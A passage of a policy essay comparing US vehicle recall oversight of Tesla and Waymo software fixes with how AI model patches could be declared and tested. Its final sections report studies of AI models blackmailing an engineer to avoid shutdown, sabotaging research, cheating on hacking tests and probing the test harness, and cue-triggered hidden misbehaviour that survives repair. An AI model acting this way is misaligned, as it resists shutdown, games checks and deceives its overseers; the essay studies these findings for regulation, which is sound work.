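The other investigation, PE24033, concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets people move a parked Tesla with a phone app. The cars sometimes hit parking gates, short posts and other parked cars. In two crashes, the system did not detect that snow had covered the front cameras. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the case lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among about 2.6 million cars. Almost all the crashes caused minor damage, and none injured anyone. Tesla sent the first two of six updates nine days after NHTSA opened the case in January 2025, and the last in November. The updates improved the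 detection of blocked cameras, gates and other objects. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and mild.

When the case opened, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the Standing General Order, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*, so NHTSA needed owners' complaints to notice the problem. The lack of reports doesn't show that Tesla broke the order, which generally doesn't cover minor parking damage.

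The outcomes look odd beside two headlight recalls, 24V-904 and 24V-208. The headlights in 24V-208 were too bright (Popa, 2026, *Tesla recalls 20,349 cars after NHTSA rejects its headlight defence*).

| Fault | Cars | Reports | Crashes | Broke a written standard? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering headlights | 25 | 15 warranty claims | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Over-bright headlights | 20,349 | 3 warranty claims, 1 field report | None known | Yes | Yes |
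| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | About 25,900 | None known | Not alleged | No |
| Smart Summon | About 2.6 million | 159 | 97 | Not alleged | No |

A maker whose cars break a federal standard has to file even if it thinks the risk is trivial, but it can then ask for an exemption. Tesla asked for one over the bright headlights in April 2024, and NHTSA refused in July 2026. The process was slow, but Tesla had to argue openly that the risk was low. When no standard applies, someone has to show an unreasonable risk before the maker must file.

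There is a good case that NHTSA treated both problems proportionately. Drivers reported unexpected braking thousands of times without a collision, which suggests that most could cope with it. A recall in 2026 would have required hundreds of thousands of letters about a fault that had almost disappeared. Fewer than 1% of Summon sessions led to an incident, and Congress did not write the recall law to deal with dented bumpers.

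The opposing view is that Tesla repaired possible defects without having to declare them. NHTSA stated in both closing documents that it had not ruled out a safety defect. Tesla never had to file a public history of when it learned of each problem, or report how many cars had installed each update. The fall in complaints is weak evidence that the updates worked, because NHTSA noticed that braking complaints rose and fell with publicity. The cause of the snow crashes was known, which can be enough to establish a defect under the agency's 2016 bulletin. The FSD investigation concerns a similar failure to detect blocked cameras, in cars traveling much faster.

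NHTSA's judgment that the risk was low seems reasonable in both cases, but it meant that Tesla could skip the public filing as well as the letters. A short filing without letters would have taken little effort. For Summon, NHTSA's closing document partly fills the gap by listing all six updates with their dates. However, drivers had to wait 15 months for it, and it exists only because NHTSA opened an investigation.

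### Autopilot updates left out of the recall

A maker can also declare one repair as a recall and release related ones without declaring them. In April 2024, four months after the Autopilot recall, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether that recall was adequate. One reason, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), was that Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns.

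NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) names two software updates that Tesla left out of its recall. One was meant to reduce crashes in which a car skids on a wet road, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where drivers have to turn. NHTSA had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall. For each update, NHTSA asked why Tesla had left it out, how Tesla had found the problem, and what reduction in crashes Tesla had expected and achieved. NHTSA also asked again whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, why.

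Tesla may have a good answer. Any car can skid on a wet road, so software that makes skids less likely could be an improvement to a reasonably safe car. But many of the crashes in the Autopilot investigation happened on slippery surfaces, which makes the update look like a repair. The public can't tell which is right, because Tesla asked for its whole first response to be confidential and no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

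### Which model patches to declare

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public about a patch, and their ordinary release notes can be vague. In its April 2025 note on a GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentioned subtle changes to how the model responded. The update made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and then publicly explained what had gone wrong.

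Developers sometimes disclose much more. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. It estimated how many users had such conversations and reported that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65% to 80%. The announcement covered much of what a Part 573 report contains, but not a dated history of when the company learned of the problem. Developers can evidently produce such a history, since Anthropic published one in September 2025 for three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse, although it presented them as problems of quality rather than safety.

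A rule would have to identify which patches matter. Ball suggested that carmakers send NHTSA every update, label it minor or major, and let the agency audit the labels. AI developers may change prompts, filters and routing so often that a regulator could never read all the filings. They could instead log every change to a deployed model's behaviour and the reason for it, let the regulator inspect the log, and file a public declaration only for patches that correct a safety defect.

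As with cars, whether a patch has to be declared as a recall should depend on how dangerous the old version was. The size of the patch is a poor test, because one new line in a system prompt may stop a dangerous answer, while months of retraining may only improve the model's poetry. The painkiller error in the earlier example put about seven children a year in hospital, so a patch for it needs to be declared. If the rate had been one in 20 million answers instead of one in 20,000, the same assumptions would give about one hospital case in 137 years, and a patch that halved the rate would be an ordinary improvement.

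A new model version may change thousands of behaviours at once, so a developer could easily hide a safety repair in a general upgrade. The developer should have to declare the repair if it knew of the defect and expected the new version to remove it, even if it would have released that version anyway. NHTSA was similarly broad in the recall query, where it asked about every update that might relate to the Autopilot crashes.

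The developer should send the patch first, as Tesla did with its headlights. But if a report of harm or a failed safety test prompted the patch, the developer could give the regulator a brief notice within five working days of releasing it and decide later whether the fault was a safety defect. A rule like this would have put the flickering headlights on record in August instead of December. The regulator would receive some notices about faults that turned out to be harmless, but that is acceptable because it would not have to wait for the developer's decision.

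The full declaration could follow the vehicle report closely. The painkiller figures below are again invented, and assume that the fault lasted 90 days.

| Item | Flickering headlights | Painkiller error |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Lamps flicker at certain temperatures | Model confuses two strengths and recommends a triple dose |
| Extent | 25 cars, all affected | 36 million answers about doses, about 1,800 of them wrong |
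| History | Found 12 August, repair began 16 August, recall decided 22 November | Dates of the first complaint, the first failed test and the patch |
| Known harm | 15 warranty claims, no crashes | Hospital cases the developer has heard of |
| Remedy | Software release 2024.26.8 or later | A filter in the developer's app, new weights for business customers |
| Still to do | Nothing | Parents discard the old advice, businesses switch to the new weights |

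Models differ most from cars in the last row. Once the headlights stopped flickering, the owners were safe. But a parent may have written the model's wrong dose on the bottle, and will go on using it even after the developer fixes the model. The developer should therefore have to send the notice even if every copy already has the patch. It can often search stored conversations for the error and write to the account holders, but not when it has deleted the conversations or when a business customer doesn't let it keep records. Those businesses would need their own notice so that they could warn their users and check that the patch works with their prompts.

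### Too many notices, or too much detail

NHTSA expects about 976 recall reports and 51.4 million owner letters a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Vehicle Defect Reporting Gets OMB Nod*. A company that notified all 500 million users of a chatbot once would send nearly ten times as many notices, and people would soon stop reading them.

In its 2025 proposal on electronic notices, NHTSA argued that more notices through more channels generally get more cars repaired, citing in part the Takata airbag recalls, where repeated contact had reached owners who ignored earlier letters. Carmakers doubted that repeating the same text by email would achieve much. NHTSA's evidence applies to people who still have a dangerous product and need to act. It doesn't show that people will read about faults that no longer affect them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to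 H.R. 7389* (2026) would let car owners choose to receive only electronic notices. This would save paper, but owners would still have to read the notices.

A developer should therefore write only to people who may have received a bad answer or who need to do something. In the painkiller example, that is at most 1,800 people if the developer can find the wrong answers, or everyone who asked about children's doses if it can't. Everyone else could check a public register.

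Disclosure could also discourage repairs. Musk's complaints show that companies dislike the headlines, and a developer might leave a fault alone to avoid them. If only a patch triggered the duty to declare, a developer could avoid that duty by doing nothing. The duty should therefore begin when the developer knows of the defect or should have known, as NHTSA wrote to Tesla, and the patch should count as evidence of what the developer knew. Tesla repaired its headlights within days despite the risk of a recall, which is mildly reassuring but isn't evidence about faults that companies chose not to fix.

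Attackers are a more serious worry when the fault is that certain wording gets a model to give dangerous instructions. If the developer publishes the exact wording, people can try it on rival models, on open-weight copies that nobody can patch, and in altered form on the repaired model. Software companies often fix a security flaw first and publish the details later, commonly after about 90 days. An AI developer could give the regulator the full details at once but, until other developers had time to respond, publish only the type of harm, the versions affected and the dates.

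The painkiller error wouldn't help attackers, so the developer would have no security reason to hide it. Even for a dangerous trick, the developer shouldn't be able to keep the whole record secret, as Tesla did with its response about the Autopilot updates. A carmaker's Part 573 report is public even when the engineering evidence behind it is confidential, and the same division would work for models.

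## Whether the fix worked: the Tesla Autopilot and Waymo school bus recalls

After a maker declares a defect and releases a fix, somebody has to check that the fix works. Section 30120 of title 49 requires a replacement or refund if a repair is inadequate. It doesn't define an adequate repair, except to exclude one that substantially impairs the vehicle's operation. NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether a maker has reasonably met its duty to remedy a defect, and order further action if it hasn't. Normally the agency starts with a recall query.

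The right to a replacement or refund helps an owner whose dealer botches a repair. It is less useful when every car gets the same software, because a fix that is inadequate for one car is probably inadequate for all of them. The realistic consequence is then a second software fix. Tesla is unlikely to buy back two million cars, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns every car it recalled over school buses, so there is no outside owner to refund.

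Some software repairs are fairly easy to check. In 2024 Ford recalled Maverick pickups whose rear camera image could freeze in reverse, and dealers updated the software. NHTSA then received five complaints of frozen images in repaired trucks and opened a recall query in October 2026. The image should never freeze, so even a few complaints suggest something is still wrong. The Autopilot and Waymo recalls are harder to judge, because some Autopilot drivers would crash even after a good repair and a Waymo car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons.

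### Tesla's five changes to Autopilot

The Autopilot recall of December 2023 (23V-838) covered all 2,031,220 cars with any version of Autopilot. By the end of its investigation, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and its remedy had five parts.

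| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autopilot has stopped steering | An optional setting turns Autopilot on with one pull of the lever instead of two. If the driver then overrides the steering by accident, cruise control also switches off and the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | The car demands more attention as it approaches traffic lights and similar controls |
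| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | The car monitors them more closely just after they turn it on |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the drive | Tesla suspends Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are easy to miss | The text is larger and higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

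All five changes succeed only if drivers behave differently, because none of them makes Autopilot better at detecting a stopped truck. Engineers can't determine from the code whether drivers will do so. NHTSA later asked Tesla how it had tested each change on human participants and whether it had predicted what percentage of crashes the change would prevent.

### Problems in the repaired cars

When NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ24009, in April 2024, it already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. The opening summary, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists no injuries from these crashes. They fell into the same three groups as the crashes in the original investigation.

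| Type of crash | Original investigation | Cars with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crash types barely changed, which is what we would expect if the remedy did nothing, but also if it prevented half the crashes of every type. And 20 crashes are too few to detect a change in one type. Tesla intended the single-pull setting to address the accidental overrides in the last group. If the setting had halved those crashes and changed nothing else, a sample of 20 would still contain five or more of them about one time in eight.

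NHTSA also tested the remedy at its own research centre. With the cabin camera covered, its staff found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. This is stronger evidence than the crash count because the testers could hold other conditions steady, but the test was preliminary and doesn't show how the software behaves when the camera has a clear view. Drivers can cover the camera, though, so a remedy for misuse ought to work when they do.

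The single-pull setting had a more basic problem. In cars already on the road, it was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu. NHTSA's testers confirmed that the driver could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had installed the remedy in 98.8% of the recalled cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but a car can count as remedied even if nobody has ever turned the setting on. NHTSA therefore asked for the number of cars with the setting on and off in each week since the recall. The drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably not the ones who will search a menu for a safety setting, though Tesla could argue for keeping it optional because some drivers prefer the old control and will make more mistakes with an unfamiliar one.

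After releasing the remedy, Tesla also changed the sensitivity and sampling period of the extra monitoring that follows activation. NHTSA didn't say whether this made the monitoring stricter or more lenient, and asked Tesla why it made the change and what effect it had. Unlike with a replacement steering arm, a maker can weaken a software remedy with a later update, so a test of the first version may not apply to the one people are driving.

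Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought NHTSA's letter showed that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. TTNews' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes him as saying that Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy". The optional setting supports this criticism, but the letter as a whole doesn't prove it, because NHTSA still had to investigate the concerns it listed.

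### Why the crash count needs mileage

NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven on Autopilot with the remedy and without it. Those mileages are needed to compare crash rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that cars without the remedy have one relevant crash for every 5 million miles on Autopilot, and that cars with the remedy have had 20 such crashes. The rate would be lower with the remedy only if those cars had driven more than 100 million miles on Autopilot.

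| Miles on Autopilot with the remedy | Crashes expected if the remedy does nothing | Actual crashes | Change in the crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10 | 20 | Doubled |
| 100 million | 20 | 20 | None |
| 200 million | 40 | 20 | Halved |

The same 20 crashes could mean that the remedy is dangerous, useless or very good, depending on how many miles the cars drove. Even when the mileage is known, 20 crashes are too few for a precise estimate. In the middle row, they would be consistent with anything from a fall of about 40% in the true crash rate to a rise of about 50%. With 200 crashes over a billion miles, the range would shrink to roughly 15% in either direction.

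NHTSA also asked for monthly figures from January 2021 until the recall, and weekly figures after it. The first 20 crashes happened between December and April, when roads are often slippery, so a fair comparison would use earlier winters, which the monthly figures cover. The agency also asked for miles driven with Autopilot off. This would help because if drivers find the new warnings annoying and stop using Autopilot, Autopilot crashes will fall, but some of them may crash while steering for themselves.

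Comparing repaired and unrepaired cars over the same weeks would avoid seasonal differences. But owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who don't, and an over-the-air update can soon leave very few unrepaired cars to compare. Tesla's undeclared updates also made the remedy's effect harder to isolate, because some targeted the same kinds of crash. NHTSA therefore asked, for each crash, which software the car was running, which parts of the remedy it had, and how long before impact it had last warned the driver.

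Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. NHTSA appears to have published no conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. Autopilot cars cover a great deal of mileage, though it can take time to build up. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the remedy reduced crashes.

### How Waymo's cars began passing school buses

Waymo's cars have no driver who could ignore a warning, so the company could expect a software change to alter the cars' behaviour directly. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to an update.

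Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It relied on predictions of what other road users intended to do. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of making those predictions, which was in wide use by mid-September. The feature had not caused problems at school buses before, but with the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

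| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds too early, the first event that Waymo traces to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE25013 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars |
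| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it has a fix and will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars |

NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week and judged other incidents likely. Waymo's engineers found the fault that October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars were passing.

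The hotfix keeps a car from prioritizing clearing the way when it should stay stopped for a school bus. Waymo validated the change before releasing it and told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The last citation was on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. The remedy looked complete based on those facts.

### Violations after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Its lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 violations from that letter in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School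 Bus Passing Problems*.

Those five violations are weak evidence against the hotfix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some or all of the cars involved may not have received it yet. The later violations are stronger evidence. By mid-January the district had counted 24, so at least five happened after the letter, when every recalled car had the new software. They occurred within about eight weeks that included the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. This does not suggest a large improvement, although the numbers are small and Waymo's mileage may have changed.

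In early December, the district gave Waymo access to a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test of two of its cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A parking lot is a good place to check whether a car recognises different buses, but it can't reproduce a busy road where other drivers are passing the bus and the car may have to determine whether it is in someone's way.

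The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. But in 2026, when its cars had trouble with construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026).

### The remote assistant's wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, examined one of the later violations, which happened in Austin on 12 January. Its preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

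At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car but doesn't steer it. Another car passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

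The software worked in part, since the car stopped and waited. According to the NTSB, the car then moved because a person gave it false information, and nothing suggests that it moved to get out of the bus's way. Waymo could therefore say that the recall remedy had worked and that this was a different fault.

But the car stopped for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm, which is the defect Waymo's own filing describes. A child crossing the road would face the same danger whichever part of the system was responsible. The assistant's error also doesn't mean the software was free of fault, because Waymo designed a car that could ask a remote worker about signals directly in front of it and act on a wrong answer. To decide how much of the fault was human, investigators would need to know what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and whether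 the car's own sensors had detected the stop arms.

NHTSA needs the cause of each later violation to decide what Waymo should do next.

| What Waymo's records show | What went wrong | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The car was running the old software | The update hadn't reached it | Finish the installation |
| The car moved because it thought it was blocking the bus | The software fix failed | A better remedy for the same defect |
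| The car moved for a reason that the old software handled correctly | The update caused a regression | A decision on whether there is a new defect |
| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | The fault lies in remote assistance or in how the car relies on it | New safeguards there, and a decision on whether the recall was too narrow |

Recall law covers vehicles and their equipment, so a maker might argue that it doesn't cover a worker in Michigan. But in its letter to Tesla, NHTSA defined the driving system to include related software, data and other systems "on or off the vehicle". That approach is sensible for robotaxis, because when a car can't handle a bus without help, the help is part of how it drives.

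The NTSB has apparently not published a probable cause or any recommendations since this March 2026 account. It is also investigating the other Austin incidents, which may not all have involved a remote assistant.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the claim on 23 January 2026, eleven days after the remote assistant's error, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026). He said that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week and that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision.

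Waymo may be right, since human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Hafezizadeh put the number of illegal passes in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district installed cameras and drivers began getting citations. If Waymo's 24 violations all came in the first half of the school year, its yearly total would be about 48, or 0.7% of the human figure. Its cars would then be safer than average only if they accounted for more than 0.7% of encounters with stopped buses in the city. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many stopped buses its cars encountered in Austin and how many times they failed to stop.

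None of the 24 violations involved a collision, which is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because the chance of a collision in each one could still be as high as about 12%.

Waymo could fairly use a favourable comparison with human drivers to argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. But the comparison wouldn't show that the remedy was adequate, because the recall was supposed to remove a particular defect. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before its December decision, and it still chose to file a recall.

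### NHTSA's second look at the Waymo recall

NHTSA had given Waymo until 20 January to answer questions, including whether the recall sufficiently addressed the problem, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query replaced the preliminary evaluation. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

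In its opening statement, NHTSA referred to "a large number of reported incidents" but gave no total. It found that a majority of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the remedy. This could be true even if the remedy reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the remedy, and the agency collected incidents for almost a year after it. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before and 15 in the twelve months after. Then 60% came after the remedy, although the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. If Waymo's driving also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

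NHTSA is nevertheless right to investigate. Some crashes with children who run into the road are unavoidable, but a school bus with flashing lights is visible, and the law requires every driver to stop for it. A remedy that cuts the rate at which the cars pass these buses by three quarters may be an improvement and still be inadequate.

Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging because the period includes parts of two school terms, but it also includes the summer break. A car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and the first event Waymo traced to the fault produced none. If the violations did stop in March, the cause may have been a later update or a change to remote assistance rather than the remedy Waymo declared in December.

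### Testing whether a remedy is adequate

A maker should describe a defect by the dangerous event as well as its technical cause. A bus driver can see a car pass a stopped school bus, but only Waymo can check whether the car wrongly predicted that it was blocking the bus. Engineers need to know the technical cause to write a fix, but the regulator should judge the remedy by whether the dangerous event stops. If the event continues for another reason, the maker should have to explain that reason and address it, even if the original code now works.

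When testers can reproduce the fault, they should run the old and new software under the same conditions, as NHTSA did with the covered camera. They also need enough trials. If a robotaxi wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, a tester who stages 100 encounters has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need roughly 3,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. According to Peña, Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the company could collect that many encounters within weeks. But someone would have to review the recordings of every encounter instead of waiting for citations.

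Crashes on Autopilot are much rarer, and nobody can stage them safely in large numbers, so the regulator has to judge a remedy like Tesla's by comparing crashes per mile with and without it. Before release, the maker should set a date for reporting the result and state the reduction it expects, so that it can't later call any small improvement a success. Other measures, such as how long drivers look away from the road, could show much sooner whether the warnings have any effect, but only the crash rate can show whether they prevent enough harm.

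A remedy also has to stay in effect. A safety change should be on by default unless the maker has evidence that some drivers are safer without it, and the maker should repeat the relevant tests whenever a later update affects it. Otherwise the version on the road may differ from the one the regulator approved. Waymo's original fault shows why retesting is needed, since a change to the predictions disrupted a feature that had previously worked.

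Finally, the maker has to look for harm that the remedy itself causes. Waymo had taught its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles so that they wouldn't block them. With the new software, a car should stay put in some cases where it used to move, so it may occasionally block a vehicle that needs to pass. Protecting a child crossing the road usually justifies this, but Waymo can only know how much harm the change causes if it counts the vehicles its cars block as well as the school buses they pass.

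## Testing whether a patch to an AI model worked

NHTSA tested Tesla's remedy by running the old and new software under the same conditions, and a tester can compare two versions of an AI model the same way. Asking a model 3,000 questions is also cheaper than staging 3,000 encounters with a school bus. But a model can pass a very large test and still fail in use, especially if the developer trained it on questions like the ones in the test.

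### Five kinds of patch

A developer has more ways to fix a fault than a carmaker does. The times below are rough.

| Patch | What it alters | Time to ship | How narrow its effect is | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | The instructions the model reads before each conversation | Minutes to hours | Reaches only products that use the prompt, but can affect any answer in them | Tone, and how well the model follows its other instructions |
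| Added filter | Which requests and answers get through | Hours to weeks | Affects only what it blocks | Harmless requests that it blocks by mistake |
| Further training | The weights | Days to months | Hard to predict | Anything the model used to do well |
| Rollback | The whole version | Minutes to hours, if the old version is still available | Undoes everything the update changed | Other repairs that came with the update |
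| Replacement model | Everything the old weights did | Weeks to months, unless another model is ready | Not narrow at all | Products built around the old model's habits |

Adding a line to the prompt is the quickest patch, but models don't always follow it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models often cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it rose in four models. It also shifted from web searches towards probing the system that ran the test. A developer that checked only the average, or only the web searches, would have overestimated how well the patch worked.

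A filter that catches most dangerous answers can still do harm by blocking correct ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the triple doses in the painkiller example and wrongly blocks 1% of the correct answers. Each day it would stop 19 of the 20 triple doses, along with about 4,000 correct answers. Most of the 4,000 parents can read the dose on the bottle instead, but some will guess it.

A rollback is the most predictable way to remove a regression, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves. It doesn't fix a fault that the old version also has. A replacement model may remove such a fault without anyone learning why, so the developer has to test it almost from scratch.

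Developers can combine these patches, for instance by adding a filter now and retraining the model next month. Each combination needs its own test. If the developer later removes the filter because the new weights seem fine, that changes the remedy again and requires another test.

### Whether trained-in fixes generalise

Further training can correct a fault wherever people use the new weights, including in business customers' products. The correction also has to work in situations the developer didn't train on. The best evidence on whether it does comes from attempts to correct a much stranger fault than a wrong dose.

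In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

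| Training data | Amount (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

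Training on dilemmas like those in the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice conversations, which looked much less like the test, produced the best overall result on the audits. A developer could truthfully report a fall from 22% to 1% on the test with either patch, but only the advice conversations did much outside it.

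Anthropic had used the narrow training in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Small changes in the method also made a large difference. The rate rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers left out the last of several rounds of drafting the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles. A regulator therefore couldn't judge a patch from a general description of how the developer trained the model.

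Kutasov and colleagues still think training directly on a narrow fault is sensible, such as one trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The painkiller error might be that narrow. But if the model confuses the strengths of medicines in general, a patch trained on children's painkillers could leave the same mistake in its answers about antibiotics.

**Faults that return with a cue.** A patched model can also behave well until something in the request resembles the data that caused the fault. Training a model to write insecure code may cause it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reproduced this known problem in GPT-4o, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful conversation.

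The repaired model gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format each answer like code, harmful answers were about ten times as common but still made up only 0.41% of the total, so the repair had removed most of the fault. Mixing the good and bad examples together from the start worked less well. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, harmful answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the code-like format.

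Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that extra good data can make a fault worse. They trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

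Their explanation is that the task and the name always appear together at first, so the model could link the odd behaviour to either one. The ordinary lists show the same task without the odd behaviour, so the model links the behaviour to the name. The researchers saw a similar effect with harmful answers. They trained the model on examples of gaming a test, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. Under that prompt, it gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but didn't change under a normal one.

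These experiments are artificial. Clarke and colleagues used small models and mixed their data before training, whereas a developer usually patches a model it has already trained. The GPT-4o repair is closer to a real patch, and it mostly worked. But in both studies, a tester who asked only standard questions would have missed the remaining fault.

For *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had Claude train models to correct ten categories of fault, including deception and privacy violations. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable, so many faults evidently respond to training. But the narrow training on Sonnet 4 also raised its target score, so a better score on the target isn't enough to show that a repair is broad.

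Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, thinks that training meant to make models behave as intended often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). A regulator should therefore assume that a fix made through training is narrow until somebody has tested it more widely.

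### An adequacy test for a model patch

The tester should start by reproducing the failure on the version that people were using when it happened, with the same system prompt and filters. The developer therefore has to keep that version even after customers can no longer use it. In the painkiller example, the old model recommends a triple dose once in 20,000 answers, so 300,000 realistic questions should produce about 15 such recommendations. If they produce none, the questions aren't triggering the fault, and a clean result from the patched model wouldn't show that the patch worked.

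Before anyone runs the patched model, the regulator should set the number of questions, the number of failures allowed and exactly what counts as a failure. The failure rate allowed should depend on the harm. At one triple dose in 100,000 answers, about three children would need hospital treatment every two years, compared with seven a year before the patch. A regulator might accept that rate for a first patch or require a lower one.

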